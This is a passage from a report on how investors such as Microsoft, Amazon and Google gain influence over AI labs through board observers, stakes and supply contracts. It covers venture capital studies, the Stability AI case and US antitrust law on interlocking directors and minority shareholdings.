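The model fits an observer best when she knows something the directors cannot easily check. Suppose a lab's board is choosing between three plans for its next training run, and the observer works for the company building the data centre. If she tells the directors that the chips for two of the plans will arrive late, they will probably choose the third. The directors have formal authority over the choice, but she has most of the real authority. They are more likely to follow her advice if they have to decide that day, or if they think her employer wants what the lab wants.

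The model fits observers badly in other ways. Its agent is a subordinate whom the principal hires to investigate, which describes a lab's chief executive and staff much better than an investor's observer. An observer mostly receives information the directors already have, which gives her no real authority by itself. The directors can also ask their managers whether she is right. Her employer may be a rival that would gain from a bad decision, whereas Aghion and Tirole generally assume that the agent's favourite project is worth something to the principal. The agent in the model also cannot punish the principal by withholding chips, so the model explains persuasion but not threats.

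One extension of the model suggests that an observer could leave a board less well informed. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him may keep what he knows to himself. In the model, he shares it only if he gets more than a fraction *e* of his best outcome when she chooses, where *e* is his own chance of being informed. If a rival sends an observer, a lab's managers might similarly put less in the board papers, and the directors would then know less too.

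### Evidence from venture capital

There is no known study of whether observers change decisions at AI labs. The closest evidence is about venture capital funds, which usually appoint directors rather than observers.

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examined the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture firms made in 119 companies. The contracts divided profits, votes and board seats separately. Venture funds had a board majority in 25% of cases, founders in 14% and neither side in 61%, so in most companies each side had to persuade other directors to win a board vote.

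In almost 15% of the investments, the funds paid only part of the money at the start and made the rest conditional on later results or actions. In two of them, the first payment was 5% of the total. Funds with majorities of the votes and board seats were more likely to impose such conditions. This makes it difficult to separate an investor's access from the company's dependence on its money, because the investors with the most power on the board often controlled the next payment too.

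The 14 firms all had a relationship with the researchers, and the sample covers only 59% of the funding rounds that the 119 companies completed. The investments date from 1986 to 1999. More importantly, contracts record what investors were entitled to do but not how often they got what they wanted.

A company's need for money seems to affect who controls its board. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised money between 2002 and 2017. After the first funding round, founders and other executives controlled 48% of boards and venture funds controlled 20%. By the fourth round, the funds controlled more than 60%. The typical board after the second round had two executives, two fund directors and one independent director, who could break a tie. An observer could change the result by persuading that director.

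One study used Amazon's launch of cloud computing in 2006 to test how a start-up's need for money affects who controls its board. The launch meant many internet start-ups no longer had to buy their own servers. In the industries that benefited most, venture funds became less likely to control the board at an early funding round, compared with other industries. AI labs are in the opposite position because they need vast amounts of computing, which only a few companies, including Amazon, can supply.

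Ewens and Malenko also found some evidence that people plan for conflicts with investors. If one of the first investors had a record of replacing chief executives, the company was 19% more likely to have an independent director with a deciding vote. But their data come largely from regulatory filings and cover board seats, not conversations. They also exclude start-ups funded only by corporate investors, the closest equivalent to Amazon and Google.

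The best evidence that contact between investors and companies matters separately from money comes from new air routes. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend studied 22,986 companies between 1977 and 2006 to see what happened when a new route made it quicker for a venture investor to visit a company it had already backed. New routes shortened the journey for 1,131 pairs of investors and companies, saving an average of 126 minutes per round trip.

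The companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The chance of a stock market listing or a successful sale rose by 1.4%. The effects came mainly from lead investors, who tend to be the most involved. The researchers controlled for conditions in both cities, since local economic booms could have produced both new flights and more patents.

The investors had chosen these companies before the new flights began, so the results can't simply reflect their skill in choosing promising companies. However, Bernstein and colleagues did not count how often investors visited. They relied partly on a survey of 306 venture investors, almost 90% of whom agreed that a direct flight would make them visit more often. The companies' success also doesn't show that investors overcame resistance from founders, who presumably wanted more patents too.

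A study of directors' deaths suggests that much of investors' contribution is help with raising money. In *Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists*, Ewens and Sosyura (2023) reconstructed the boards of more than 18,000 start-ups and identified those where a venture fund's director had died. The fund kept its stake and, as far as they could tell, its seat, so the main change was who represented it on the board.

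In the three years after a director's death, the start-ups' failure rate rose by 6.7 percentage points, from an average of 31%. They also became 17% less likely to raise another round. The deaths had no detectable effect on product launches, hiring or the replacement of chief executives. The dead directors' contacts and reputations with other investors seem to have been hard to replace. Directors may still influence management, because the new directors may have been just as good at putting pressure on the chief executive.

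Founders also have good reason to listen to a venture fund, because it makes money when the company does well. They should be more suspicious of advice from an investor that is also a supplier or rival, so access might give investors less influence at an AI lab than these studies suggest.

### Stability AI

At Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, investors with access to the board failed for more than a year to get what they wanted. Much of what is known about the case comes from *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), which draws on 20 interviews, many of them anonymous, and hundreds of pages of documents.

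Coatue, a New York hedge fund, and Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, led a $101 million funding round in September 2022 that valued the company at $1 billion. Sri Viswanath of Coatue became a director, and Gaurav Gupta of Lightspeed became an observer. Coatue had plenty of influence at first. Viswanath helped hire the head of engineering and the chief people officer, and a colleague of his worked on strategy and day-to-day operations.

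By the end of January 2023, Viswanath had told Stability that it should replace its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, but it didn't. Later that year, Lightspeed told Stability's leaders that it was surprised by how much cash the company had, and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard earlier. Even an investor with an observer apparently lacked a clear picture of the finances. Another investor, which had no seat, kept reminding a writer at The Information that it was just a "minority investor". Such an investor probably did know less, though the writer took this as an attempt to avoid blame.

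Coatue gave up its Stability AI board seat on 5 October 2023. *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reports that one source attributed this to a conflict of interest, because Intel was investing just under $50 million in Stability and Coatue owned a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. Gupta also gave up his observer role that autumn, reportedly over disagreements about the company's direction.

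On 24 October, 19 days after leaving the board, Coatue wrote to Stability's leaders demanding that Mostaque resign and that the company negotiate a sale. A Stability spokesperson defended Mostaque and denied that the company was trying to sell itself. Mostaque said he held most of the votes and that there was no mechanism for removing him. Fortune (2024) reported that he resigned as chief executive and left the board in March 2024, after quarrels with investors and the departure of several senior staff.

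The investors eventually got the result they wanted, but their board roles probably did not produce it. Viswanath stayed on the board for about eight months after calling for a new chief executive, and Coatue made its most forceful demand after he had left the board. The letter leaked, which according to Mathews and Garfinkle made it harder for the company to progress.

Stability was also running out of money. Around the time of Intel's investment, it was spending about $8 million a month on bills and payroll and earning a fraction of that. Data Center Dynamics, citing Forbes, reported that the company had forecast $99 million of computing costs for 2023 and did not plan to pay Amazon's $7 million bill for August on time. It also owed $1 million to Google and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another cloud company. Mostaque said there were better chief executives to expand a business.

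Intel may have had more success than Coatue without any known place on the board. Two people familiar with the deal told Bergen and Metz that part of Intel's investment depended on Stability using Intel's processors. The company denied that its funding depended on any specific hardware. If the sources were right, Intel's money influenced an important technical decision, though asking a company to use certain chips is a much smaller request than asking it to remove a founder who controls the votes.

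### An invented vote on a three-month delay

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 March. Testers find faults in it, and the managers draft a proposal to wait until 1 June. The board's seven directors will vote on 10 February, and four favour the delay. Each of the lab's three commercial partners would lose $60 million in sales if the release were delayed.

The partner's observer receives the papers on 5 February and sees that most of the faults are in one feature. The partner offers to lend the lab 30 engineers, who could help fix it in six weeks. The observer phones the chief executive the next day and then speaks to two directors. At the meeting, the managers present a six-week delay as an alternative. One director changes his mind, and the board chooses the shorter delay by four votes to three. The partner's loss falls to about $30 million. The partner does not have to threaten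 anyone, but it needs the five days before the meeting. If the lab had withheld the paper describing the faults because the partner sells a rival model, the observer would have had nothing to respond to.

**The partner with quarterly accounts** will probably learn about the delay when the lab's customers do, and can only complain about it. The lab has 45 days to send its accounts for the last quarter of the previous year, so they may not arrive until 14 February, four days after the vote, and the delay would not appear in them anyway. The next set, covering January to March, is due by 15 May.

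The partner that supplies the computing power has no observer and receives no accounts, but the lab has booked its chips from 1 March at $40 million a month and has to pay whether it uses them or not. The managers can't tell the board what a delay would cost until they have asked the partner whether they can move the booking. They phone in late January, before the board's observer has heard anything, and the partner offers to move the booking by up to six weeks for free. The board paper then shows that a six-week delay costs nothing in unused chips, while a three-month delay costs $60 million. The partner's offer has made the shorter delay look much better to the board, although the partner hasn't spoken to any director.

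The supplier's influence depends on the contract's terms, though. If the lab could move the booking freely, or use the chips to train another model, it would not need to ask the supplier. The supplier might then hear about the delay as late as the partner with the accounts, and have no way to make the delay more expensive.

### Does access add anything to dependence?

A sceptic could argue that labs listen to the companies they cannot do without, and that observer seats and information rights are mostly a by-product of that dependence. In the best-known case, Microsoft had no observer at OpenAI in November 2023, yet its offer to hire the staff put heavy pressure on the board. At Stability AI, a director and an observer could not remove the chief executive. Ewens and Malenko's cloud computing result also supports the argument, since investors lost control of boards when founders needed less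 of their money.

The main weakness of this argument is that a supplier can influence a decision before it is made only if it knows the decision is coming or if the managers consider its reaction themselves. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, but Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand and could act only afterward. The airline study also suggests that more contact between the same investor and company can matter.

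Access and dependence might combine to give an investor influence. Suppose an investor can change a decision only if it learns of the decision in time and the lab then gives in.

| Investor | Hears in time | Lab gives way if it objects | Decisions it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab barely needs it; no access | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Lab barely needs it; has an observer | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Lab depends on it; no access | 30% | 50% | 15% |
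| Lab depends on it; has an observer | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Lab depends on it; close commercial contact but no observer | 70% | 50% | 35% |

On these figures, an observer adds 5 percentage points to an investor's influence if the lab barely needs that investor, and 25 points if the lab depends on it. Access would then be most valuable to the investors that already have the most power. But a cloud company that hears about most plans through its engineers and sales staff would gain only 5 points from an observer.

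An observer seat probably adds little on most decisions for the largest cloud partners, because they already learn so much through their contracts. The exceptions are matters the lab doesn't discuss with its suppliers, such as a deal with another cloud company or a plan to replace the chief executive. This argument is less convincing for an investor such as a chipmaker, which a lab may need badly but which is less involved in its daily work.

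To separate the effect of access from that of an investor's other sources of influence, researchers would need cases where one changed and the other didn't. Microsoft is a promising case because it stopped attending OpenAI's board meetings in July 2024 but kept its investment, approval right and cloud business. If OpenAI's managers took Microsoft's wishes into account just as often afterwards, the observer seat probably added little. But Microsoft had attended for only about seven months, and OpenAI was enlarging its board during that time. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is another possible test because it probably ended any contractual right Amazon and Google had to see budgets, while their cloud contracts continued.

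The opposite test would be to study a lab that finds a second source of computing while its first supplier keeps a board observer. If the lab then stopped adopting the observer's suggestions, her influence probably came from the lab's dependence on the supplier's chips. Researchers could also compare similar decisions made at meetings an observer attended and at meetings she missed because of illness or a cancelled flight.

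All of these tests would need internal documents, because plans that managers abandon early don't show up in votes or minutes. Aghion and Tirole point out the same problem with counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate, since subordinates may not propose what they expect the boss to reject. The most useful evidence would be the managers' early drafts and their messages about why they changed them. Outsiders rarely see these unless a court makes a company hand them over, as happened in Musk's case against OpenAI.

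## US antitrust law on shared directors, observers and minority stakes

An Amazon executive who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly break US antitrust law, even if she never passed secrets between them. But Amazon can buy billions of dollars of non-voting shares in Anthropic without notifying the government first. Board observers are somewhere between these two cases, and no court has decided exactly how the law applies to them.

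### The ban on shared directors

An interlocking directorate exists when one person or firm serves on the boards of two competing companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, provides that "No person shall, at the same time, serve as a director or officer" of both. Congress extended the ban to officers in 1990, but only those whom a board elects or chooses, so it does not cover most employees.

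Two companies are competitors for this purpose if an agreement between them to stop competing would violate antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly meet that test, since they could not lawfully agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Microsoft and OpenAI probably do too. Although they are partners, both sell AI models to businesses, sometimes the same model.

A legal challenge to a shared director doesn't require proof that the director did any harm. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) quotes a court as saying that Congress wanted "to nip in the bud incipient antitrust violations". Rivals that share a director can easily coordinate or exchange secrets, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

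The ban applies only if each company has capital, surplus and undivided profits, roughly its net worth, above a figure that the FTC updates every January. The law firm BCLP gives the 2025 figure as $51.38 million, and for 2026 it is $54.402 million. There are also exceptions for companies that barely compete. They depend on "competitive sales", meaning a company's revenue in its last financial year from products that compete with the other company's. Any one of these is enough:

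- Either company had competitive sales below $5.4402 million (the 2026 figure; it was $5.138 million in 2025).
- Either company's competitive sales were less than 2% of its total sales.
- Each company's competitive sales were less than 4% of its total sales.

A director who was eligible when elected also gets up to a year to leave if a later change makes the position illegal.

The 2% exception favors companies with very large total sales. Amazon's sales in 2025 were more than $700 billion, so it could have sold about $14 billion of AI services in competition with Anthropic and still used the exception. A company that sold only AI services could not have used it with $14 billion of competing sales.

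### How a company can sit on two boards

Amazon might try to avoid Section 8 by placing one employee on OpenAI's board and another on Anthropic's, so that no individual serves on both. Amazon itself would still count as serving on both boards under a theory called deputization. Antitrust law treats a corporation as a "person", and courts have accepted that a company can serve on a board through someone it has chosen to act for it.

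The theory also covers a company that puts its agent on a competitor's board. The Ninth Circuit held in *TRW v. FTC* (1981) that Section 8 binds the companies that choose such directors as well as the directors themselves. Trial judges in New York applied similar reasoning in *Square D v. Schneider* (1991), about a hostile takeover, and *Reading v. Oaktree* (2003), about an investment firm with interests in competing cinema chains. The New York judges only let the claims proceed, and neither found that anyone had broken the law.

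Whether a director is someone's deputy depends on the facts. A Microsoft vice president who reported back to its chief executive would clearly be Microsoft's deputy. A retired hospital manager whom Microsoft had recommended but who never spoke to the company again probably would not.

The usual remedy is for the director to resign. Section 8 carries no fine, and companies rarely think one board seat is worth a lawsuit. In their January 2025 filing, the agencies said they had ended or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies in the previous few years. One was the Chinese technology company Tencent, a large shareholder in the games developer Epic Games. In December 2024, two Tencent appointees left Epic's board, and Tencent gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers.

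### Whether an observer counts as a director

Section 8 does not mention observers. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that an individual cannot evade liability by serving as an observer, which would put nearly every observer from a competitor at risk. They then argued more narrowly that an observer may be a director "in certain circumstances", for example if a company sends one to gain access to a meeting that Section 8 would otherwise bar it from. Under that test, a court would have to consider what the observer was there to do.

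The agencies' best argument is that an observer can read the same papers and hear the same discussion as the directors, so she can pass the lab's prices and release dates to a rival as easily as they can. She may be the greater risk, because an observer, unlike a director, normally owes the lab no duty of loyalty. The FTC had already taken this view in 2023, when it stopped the investment firm Quantum from getting a seat on the board of EQT, a competing gas producer. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, wrote that an observer in a rival company raised concerns about both information and influence.

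The agencies also relied on decisions in which courts looked past job titles. The most helpful is *Square D*, where the judge remarked that a company should not escape Section 8 by calling its agents on a competitor's board something other than directors or officers. But the agents in that case were going to be directors. Most deputization cases are about who the "person" is, while an observer raises the separate question of whether that person is serving as a director.

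A court would have good reasons to hold that Section 8 does not cover board observers. Congress widened the statute in 1990 but did not add observers. The ban applies without proof of harm, so companies need to know in advance whom it covers. The securities case *Obasi* also counts slightly against the agencies. The court excluded observers even though the statute in that case covered people with functions similar to a director's, wording that Section 8 lacks.

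The broad version of the agencies' argument therefore looks weak, but the narrow version is more plausible. If a company withdrew its director from a rival's board after a complaint, then sent her back as an "observer" whose advice the board always followed, a judge might well treat her as a director. Many lawyers prefer to avoid that risk. The law firm Cadwalader suggested that companies that forbid their directors and officers to join a competitor's board should also forbid them to observe it.

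As a fallback, the agencies argued that Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition", could cover an interlock that Section 8 does not. The two Republican commissioners voted for the filing but rejected this part. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the Section 5 argument did not "necessarily correctly describe the law", but he did not object to the argument about observers. He became the FTC's chairman less than two weeks later, which left the argument about observers in a stronger position than the Section 5 argument after the change of administration.

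### Musk's claims about Hoffman and Templeton

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave a court its first chance to apply Section 8 to a leading AI lab. He and his company xAI complained about Reid Hoffman, who had been a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023, and Dee Templeton ("Deannah" in the court papers), the Microsoft vice president who observed OpenAI's board until July 2024.

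The claim about Hoffman requires no new legal theory because he was a full director of both OpenAI and Microsoft. For the claim about Templeton, Musk would have to establish two new theories: that she counted as a director of OpenAI although she had no vote, and that she was there on behalf of Microsoft although she was not a Microsoft director.

Both claims might also have failed under the 2% exception. Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2023 was about $212 billion, so the exception would have applied unless more than $4.2 billion came from products that competed with OpenAI's. Competing sales that large seem unlikely, since Microsoft did not start general sales of its AI assistant for office software until November 2023. Musk could have argued that Bing competed with ChatGPT, which would have counted about $12 billion of advertising revenue toward the threshold. Microsoft would find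 the exception much harder to use today, because its AI business had reached an annualized revenue of $13 billion by January 2025.

OpenAI and Microsoft relied mostly on a simpler defence, that Hoffman and Templeton had both left. The agencies filed their statement on 10 January 2025 partly to oppose this defence. They took no position on the facts, but argued that a resignation does not automatically end a Section 8 case, because the company might share a director again or might still hold secrets it learned from the previous one.

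The first reason has decent legal authority. In *TRW*, the director had resigned and sworn to avoid such positions, but the court still let the FTC's case continue. The second reason, about secrets, is newer. A commentary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, objected that the agencies had not cited a single case for their conclusion. That objection is unfair on the first reason but about right on the second. The second reason still makes sense for an AI lab, because a plan for next year's model can still be valuable after an observer resigns.

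At a hearing in early February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she had "significant concerns" about Hoffman and Templeton (Fortune, 2025). A month later, she nevertheless dismissed the claim in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She did so because Musk first sued in August 2024, after Templeton had left, and did not mention Section 8 until he amended the complaint in November.

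The judge explained that a defendant who stops breaking the law after being sued has to prove that it will not start again. If it stopped before the lawsuit, the plaintiff has to show a present or threatened injury to have standing to seek an injunction. Musk's evidence that the interlocks might return consisted of news articles and interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board. The judge thought this was far too little.

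The judge did not discuss whether Microsoft was still benefiting from what Templeton had heard. She also did not need to decide whether an observer is a director, so she neither accepted nor rejected the agencies' argument.

The ruling makes it hard for a private rival to sue over an interlock that has already ended. A company that gets a complaint can withdraw its director or observer before anyone files a lawsuit. The ruling probably hinders the government less, because the government can sue without having been injured itself. But the judge also doubted that the reasoning in *TRW* fits later Supreme Court decisions.

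### What became of the antitrust claims

Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (May 2025) again listed a Section 8 claim, along with one under Section 7. He may have wanted to preserve the Section 8 claim for an appeal. Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* reports that the judge had by then put the antitrust claims on hold so that the dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit mission could go to trial early.

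Fortune (2026) reported that only two of the 26 claims in the November 2024 complaint reached that trial, and neither was an antitrust claim. The verdict of 18 May 2026, that Musk had sued too late, therefore did not settle any question about shared directors or observers. The trial may still have hurt his antitrust case. Witnesses spent much of the three weeks describing how fiercely AI companies compete, and the judge remarked afterwards that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought this testimony would not make the remaining allegations easier to prove.

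On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust and other remaining claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk then won an order that could lead the court to consider these claims. They described him as apparently the only private litigant to have broadly challenged the alliances between technology companies and AI labs. No later ruling on the claims is known.

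Several questions that matter to investors in AI labs therefore have no answer from any court:

- whether a board observer can ever be a "director" under Section 8
- whether Microsoft and OpenAI competed enough, and in the right years, for Section 8 to apply to them
- whether secrets that a company keeps after its director or observer leaves are a continuing injury
- whether Section 8, which covers "corporations", applied to OpenAI when a nonprofit corporation controlled the board and a limited liability company ran the business

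The last question matters less now, because OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both ordinary corporations for this purpose.

### Sharing information under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the main law on what competitors may tell each other, whether or not they share a director. It bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, such as price fixing between rivals. They judge most others, including a simple exchange of information, by their actual effect on competition.

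Sharing information can harm customers even if nobody agrees on a price. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a unit of AI use, and a cloud company that sells a competing model is about to cut its price from $10 to $8 because it expects the lab to do the same. The cloud company's observer on the lab's board then reads in the board papers that the lab will stay at $10 for another year. The cloud company cancels the cut, and its customers pay $2 more per unit than they would have.

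When competitors share information, courts look at how recent and specific it is, whether the public can get it, and how many companies compete in the market. Sharing current or future prices is much riskier than sharing last year's averages. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court let employees proceed with a lawsuit over detailed salary surveys that 14 oil companies had shared, although the employees did not allege that the companies had agreed on what to pay.

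AI partnerships are harder to judge because the lab and the cloud company are also supplier and customer. A cloud company needs the lab's prices to resell the lab's model, and a court would accept that as a legitimate reason for sharing them. It would not justify sharing them with the team that prices the cloud company's own model. The FTC's study of these partnerships found that sensitive information reached cloud companies, but the agency has not brought a Section 1 case over it.

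Such a case is slightly easier to bring when the investor has an observer, because the plaintiff can point to a contract and to the papers the observer received. The plaintiff would still have to show that competition suffered. A lab would be sensible to keep future prices out of the papers it gives an observer.

Musk also used Section 1 to challenge OpenAI's reported request that its investors not fund rivals. He called the request a group boycott, which courts treat as automatically illegal if competitors agree to stop dealing with another company. The judge found no evidence of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. xAI relied on three news articles and could not produce a statement from any investor to support its motion. The judge also noted that xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors.

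In its defence, OpenAI argued that an investor with access to its secrets could misuse them if the investor was also closely involved with a competitor. The judge accepted this as a possible justification without deciding whether it was true. The argument is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to Microsoft, which had access to OpenAI's secrets and sold competing products itself.

ChatGPT users have sued Microsoft, claiming that it weakened OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

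### Section 7 and partial ownership

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, also covers purchases of minority stakes. It bans buying "any part" of a company's shares, with no minimum percentage, if the effect may be to reduce competition substantially. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the owner does not use them to reduce competition.

The closest precedent for a supplier with a minority stake is a 1957 Supreme Court case about the chemicals company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and supplied much of its paint and fabric. The Court held that the stake violated Section 7 because it had given du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. The government had sued about 30 years after du Pont bought the shares, so an investor cannot assume that an old purchase is safe from challenge.

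The trial judge then let du Pont keep most of its General Motors shares if it passed the votes on to its own shareholders. In 1961 the Supreme Court overruled him and ordered du Pont to sell. The majority did not trust a remedy that took away the votes but left du Pont with the same financial interest.

A 2005 case is more like Amazon's position at OpenAI and Anthropic. Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative, owned about half of each of two competing dairies. After the government sued, the cooperative made its stake in one of them non-voting. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still revived the case, holding that a company can reduce competition between two businesses without controlling them. The precedent supports critics of Amazon's stakes but is far from decisive, because those stakes are much smaller, at about 14.5% of Anthropic and 5% of OpenAI.

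The 2023 merger guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department, which Andrew Ferguson kept in force when he became FTC chair, describe three ways a partial stake can harm competition. The investor may influence the company, learn its secrets, or compete less hard against it because the investor shares in its profits.

A minority stake can weaken an investor's incentive to compete even if it carries no votes. Suppose Google raises the price of Gemini and loses customers who had brought in $100 million of profit. If 40% of that business moves to Claude at the same profit, Anthropic gains $40 million, and Google's 13.3% stake in Anthropic entitles it to $5.3 million of that gain. Google recovers about 5% of what it lost, which makes the price rise slightly less costly. It would also earn money by renting Anthropic the chips that serve those customers, and this could easily be worth more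 than $5.3 million. A law that covered only Google's shareholding would not take that rental income into account.

Suppliers with stakes in several labs could also favour one over another. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon is one such company, with $50 billion in OpenAI. But its stake in Anthropic is worth far more than that, so it has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic supplied with chips.

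A Section 7 plaintiff would have to show that effects like these probably reduce competition substantially. This would be difficult now, when several labs are releasing better models every few months. It would be easier if the number of serious competitors fell to two or three, especially if the same company owned part of each.

### Which purchases the government hears about first

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before many large purchases and then wait, usually for 30 days. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million. Strategic investors in AI labs spend far more than this, but they can often avoid filing because the rules mostly count shares with the right to vote for directors.

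| Purchase above the threshold | Filing normally required? |
|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | No |
| Notes or shares that could later convert into voting shares | Not when bought; possibly when they convert |
| Part of a limited liability company, without control | No |
| Up to 10% of the voting shares, held passively | No |
| Up to 10% of the voting shares, with the right to name a director | Yes |
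| Up to 10% of the voting shares of a direct competitor | Yes, in the agencies' view |
| More than 10% of the voting shares | Yes, for most companies |

Google's $10 billion purchase of Class N shares is in the first row. Amazon's notes convert into Class N, so Amazon would not normally need to file even when it converts them. But if Google sold a large block, the shares would become voting stock, and the buyer might have to file.

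OpenAI's structure, which protects its mission from investors, may similarly spare those investors a merger filing. Its nonprofit Foundation elects the directors, so the shares that Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia bought for $110 billion in 2026 may not count as voting shares under the filing rules, even if they carry votes on other matters. The terms of the shares are private, so this is uncertain.

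The exemption for passive investors covers stakes of up to 10% if the buyer does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. Since 1978 the FTC has treated conduct such as nominating a director, having an employee serve as one, or competing with the company as a sign that a buyer is not passive. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would therefore struggle to use the exemption for voting shares in a lab, even without a board seat, while a pension fund could use it easily.

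The rule does not mention observers. A fund that sends one only to listen has some basis for arguing that it is still passive. The argument fails if the observer tells the directors which products to build, because the test is the fund's intention, and voting is only one way to act on it. A careful investor that wants an observer would file or buy non-voting shares.

In 2016 the investment fund ValueAct paid $11 million to settle a government case over its shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two competing oilfield companies that planned to merge. ValueAct had claimed to be a passive investor, but the government alleged that it planned to influence both companies.

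The agencies can challenge a purchase under Section 7, before or after it happens, even if it is exempt from filing. But they have to find out about an exempt purchase themselves, and they don't get the waiting period or the internal documents that come with a filing.

In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer merger filing form that required buyers to name certain officers and directors who held similar positions at other companies in the target's industry. This would have helped the agencies spot interlocks. An earlier draft also covered board observers, but the FTC dropped them from the final version. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the new form because the FTC had not shown that its benefits justified its costs. The next month an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and the agencies went back to the older form.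 This made little difference to the largest investments in AI labs, most of which needed no filing under either form.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The current agencies still enforce Section 8. In 2025, directors who sat on the boards of two competing care providers, Sevita and Beacon Specialized Living, gave up their overlapping seats after the FTC objected. In November of that year, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) warned companies to expect closer scrutiny. But neither agency is known to have brought a Section 8 case over an AI lab. They would have few targets, since the big technology companies have no known directors or observers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

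In May 2025 the agencies also filed a statement supporting Texas and other states in a lawsuit against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which all owned shares in competing coal producers. The states accused the funds of pressing the producers to cut output. The agencies argued that Section 7's exemption for passive investors does not protect a fund that uses its shares to reduce competition. Nobody has published evidence that Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia has done anything similar with its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no known federal inquiry into those overlapping stakes.

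Google came closest to being forced to sell a stake. In November 2024, after a judge ruled that it held an illegal monopoly in internet search, the Justice Department proposed requiring it to sell its interests in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, saying it might have unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Google kept its shares in Anthropic and has since bought billions of dollars' worth more.

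By January 2025, the FTC was examining Microsoft's broader conduct as well as its partnership with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Gains Antitrust Watchdog Support in OpenAI Battle*. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency had sent formal demands for information to several of Microsoft's competitors. The reported questions were mainly about software licences, cloud computing and how Microsoft combines AI with its other products, rather than its shares in OpenAI. The FTC has not announced a case.

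The FTC's best-known investigation of the labs themselves is a consumer protection inquiry into AI safety, not into who owns them. In October 2026 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives as part of that inquiry (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

### Do the stakes reduce competition or pay for it?

Lina Khan's views have not changed since she left the FTC, and she commented on "the deep kind of conflicts" in the week Anthropic listed. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's suppliers, resellers and rivals at once, but this does not violate Section 8 of the Clayton Act because neither has anyone on Anthropic's board.

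Defenders of these investments usually reply that labs such as Anthropic could not compete without the money. Anthropic made a version of this argument in early 2025, when it told the court in the Google search case that forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder for the lab to raise capital. A participant in the FTC study similarly thought that only a few companies could afford to build models better than the best then available, and that partnerships with cloud companies helped labs stay ahead.

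This reply has some force. Amazon and Google have together invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, which now competes with both of them. If antitrust law had blocked their early investments in 2023, when Anthropic had far fewer sources of money, Google and Amazon might have one less serious rival today. The argument is weaker for new investments, because Anthropic's listing alone was due to raise $81.3 billion, mostly from investors that do not sell AI models.

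The reply also addresses only part of Khan's objection. It is a good reason not to make Google sell its shares, but it does not justify letting Google's Gemini team learn Anthropic's plans. Regulators could require Google to keep Anthropic's confidential information from that team without limiting how much Google invests.

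## Tests of influence in British, European, investment-screening and accounting rules

Microsoft told Britain's merger regulator in May 2024 that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The admission probably helped Microsoft, because the regulator's deadline for reviewing influence acquired in 2019 had long passed. The main tests in US antitrust law are whether a share carries a vote and whether a person is a director. British, European and German merger rules, US screening of foreign investors and accounting standards use other tests, and an observer seat that means little under one can trigger a government review under another.

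### The British ladder of control

The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 recognises three levels of control, described in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025):

- Material influence: the investor can affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- De facto control: the investor can determine that policy, although it doesn't hold a majority of the votes.
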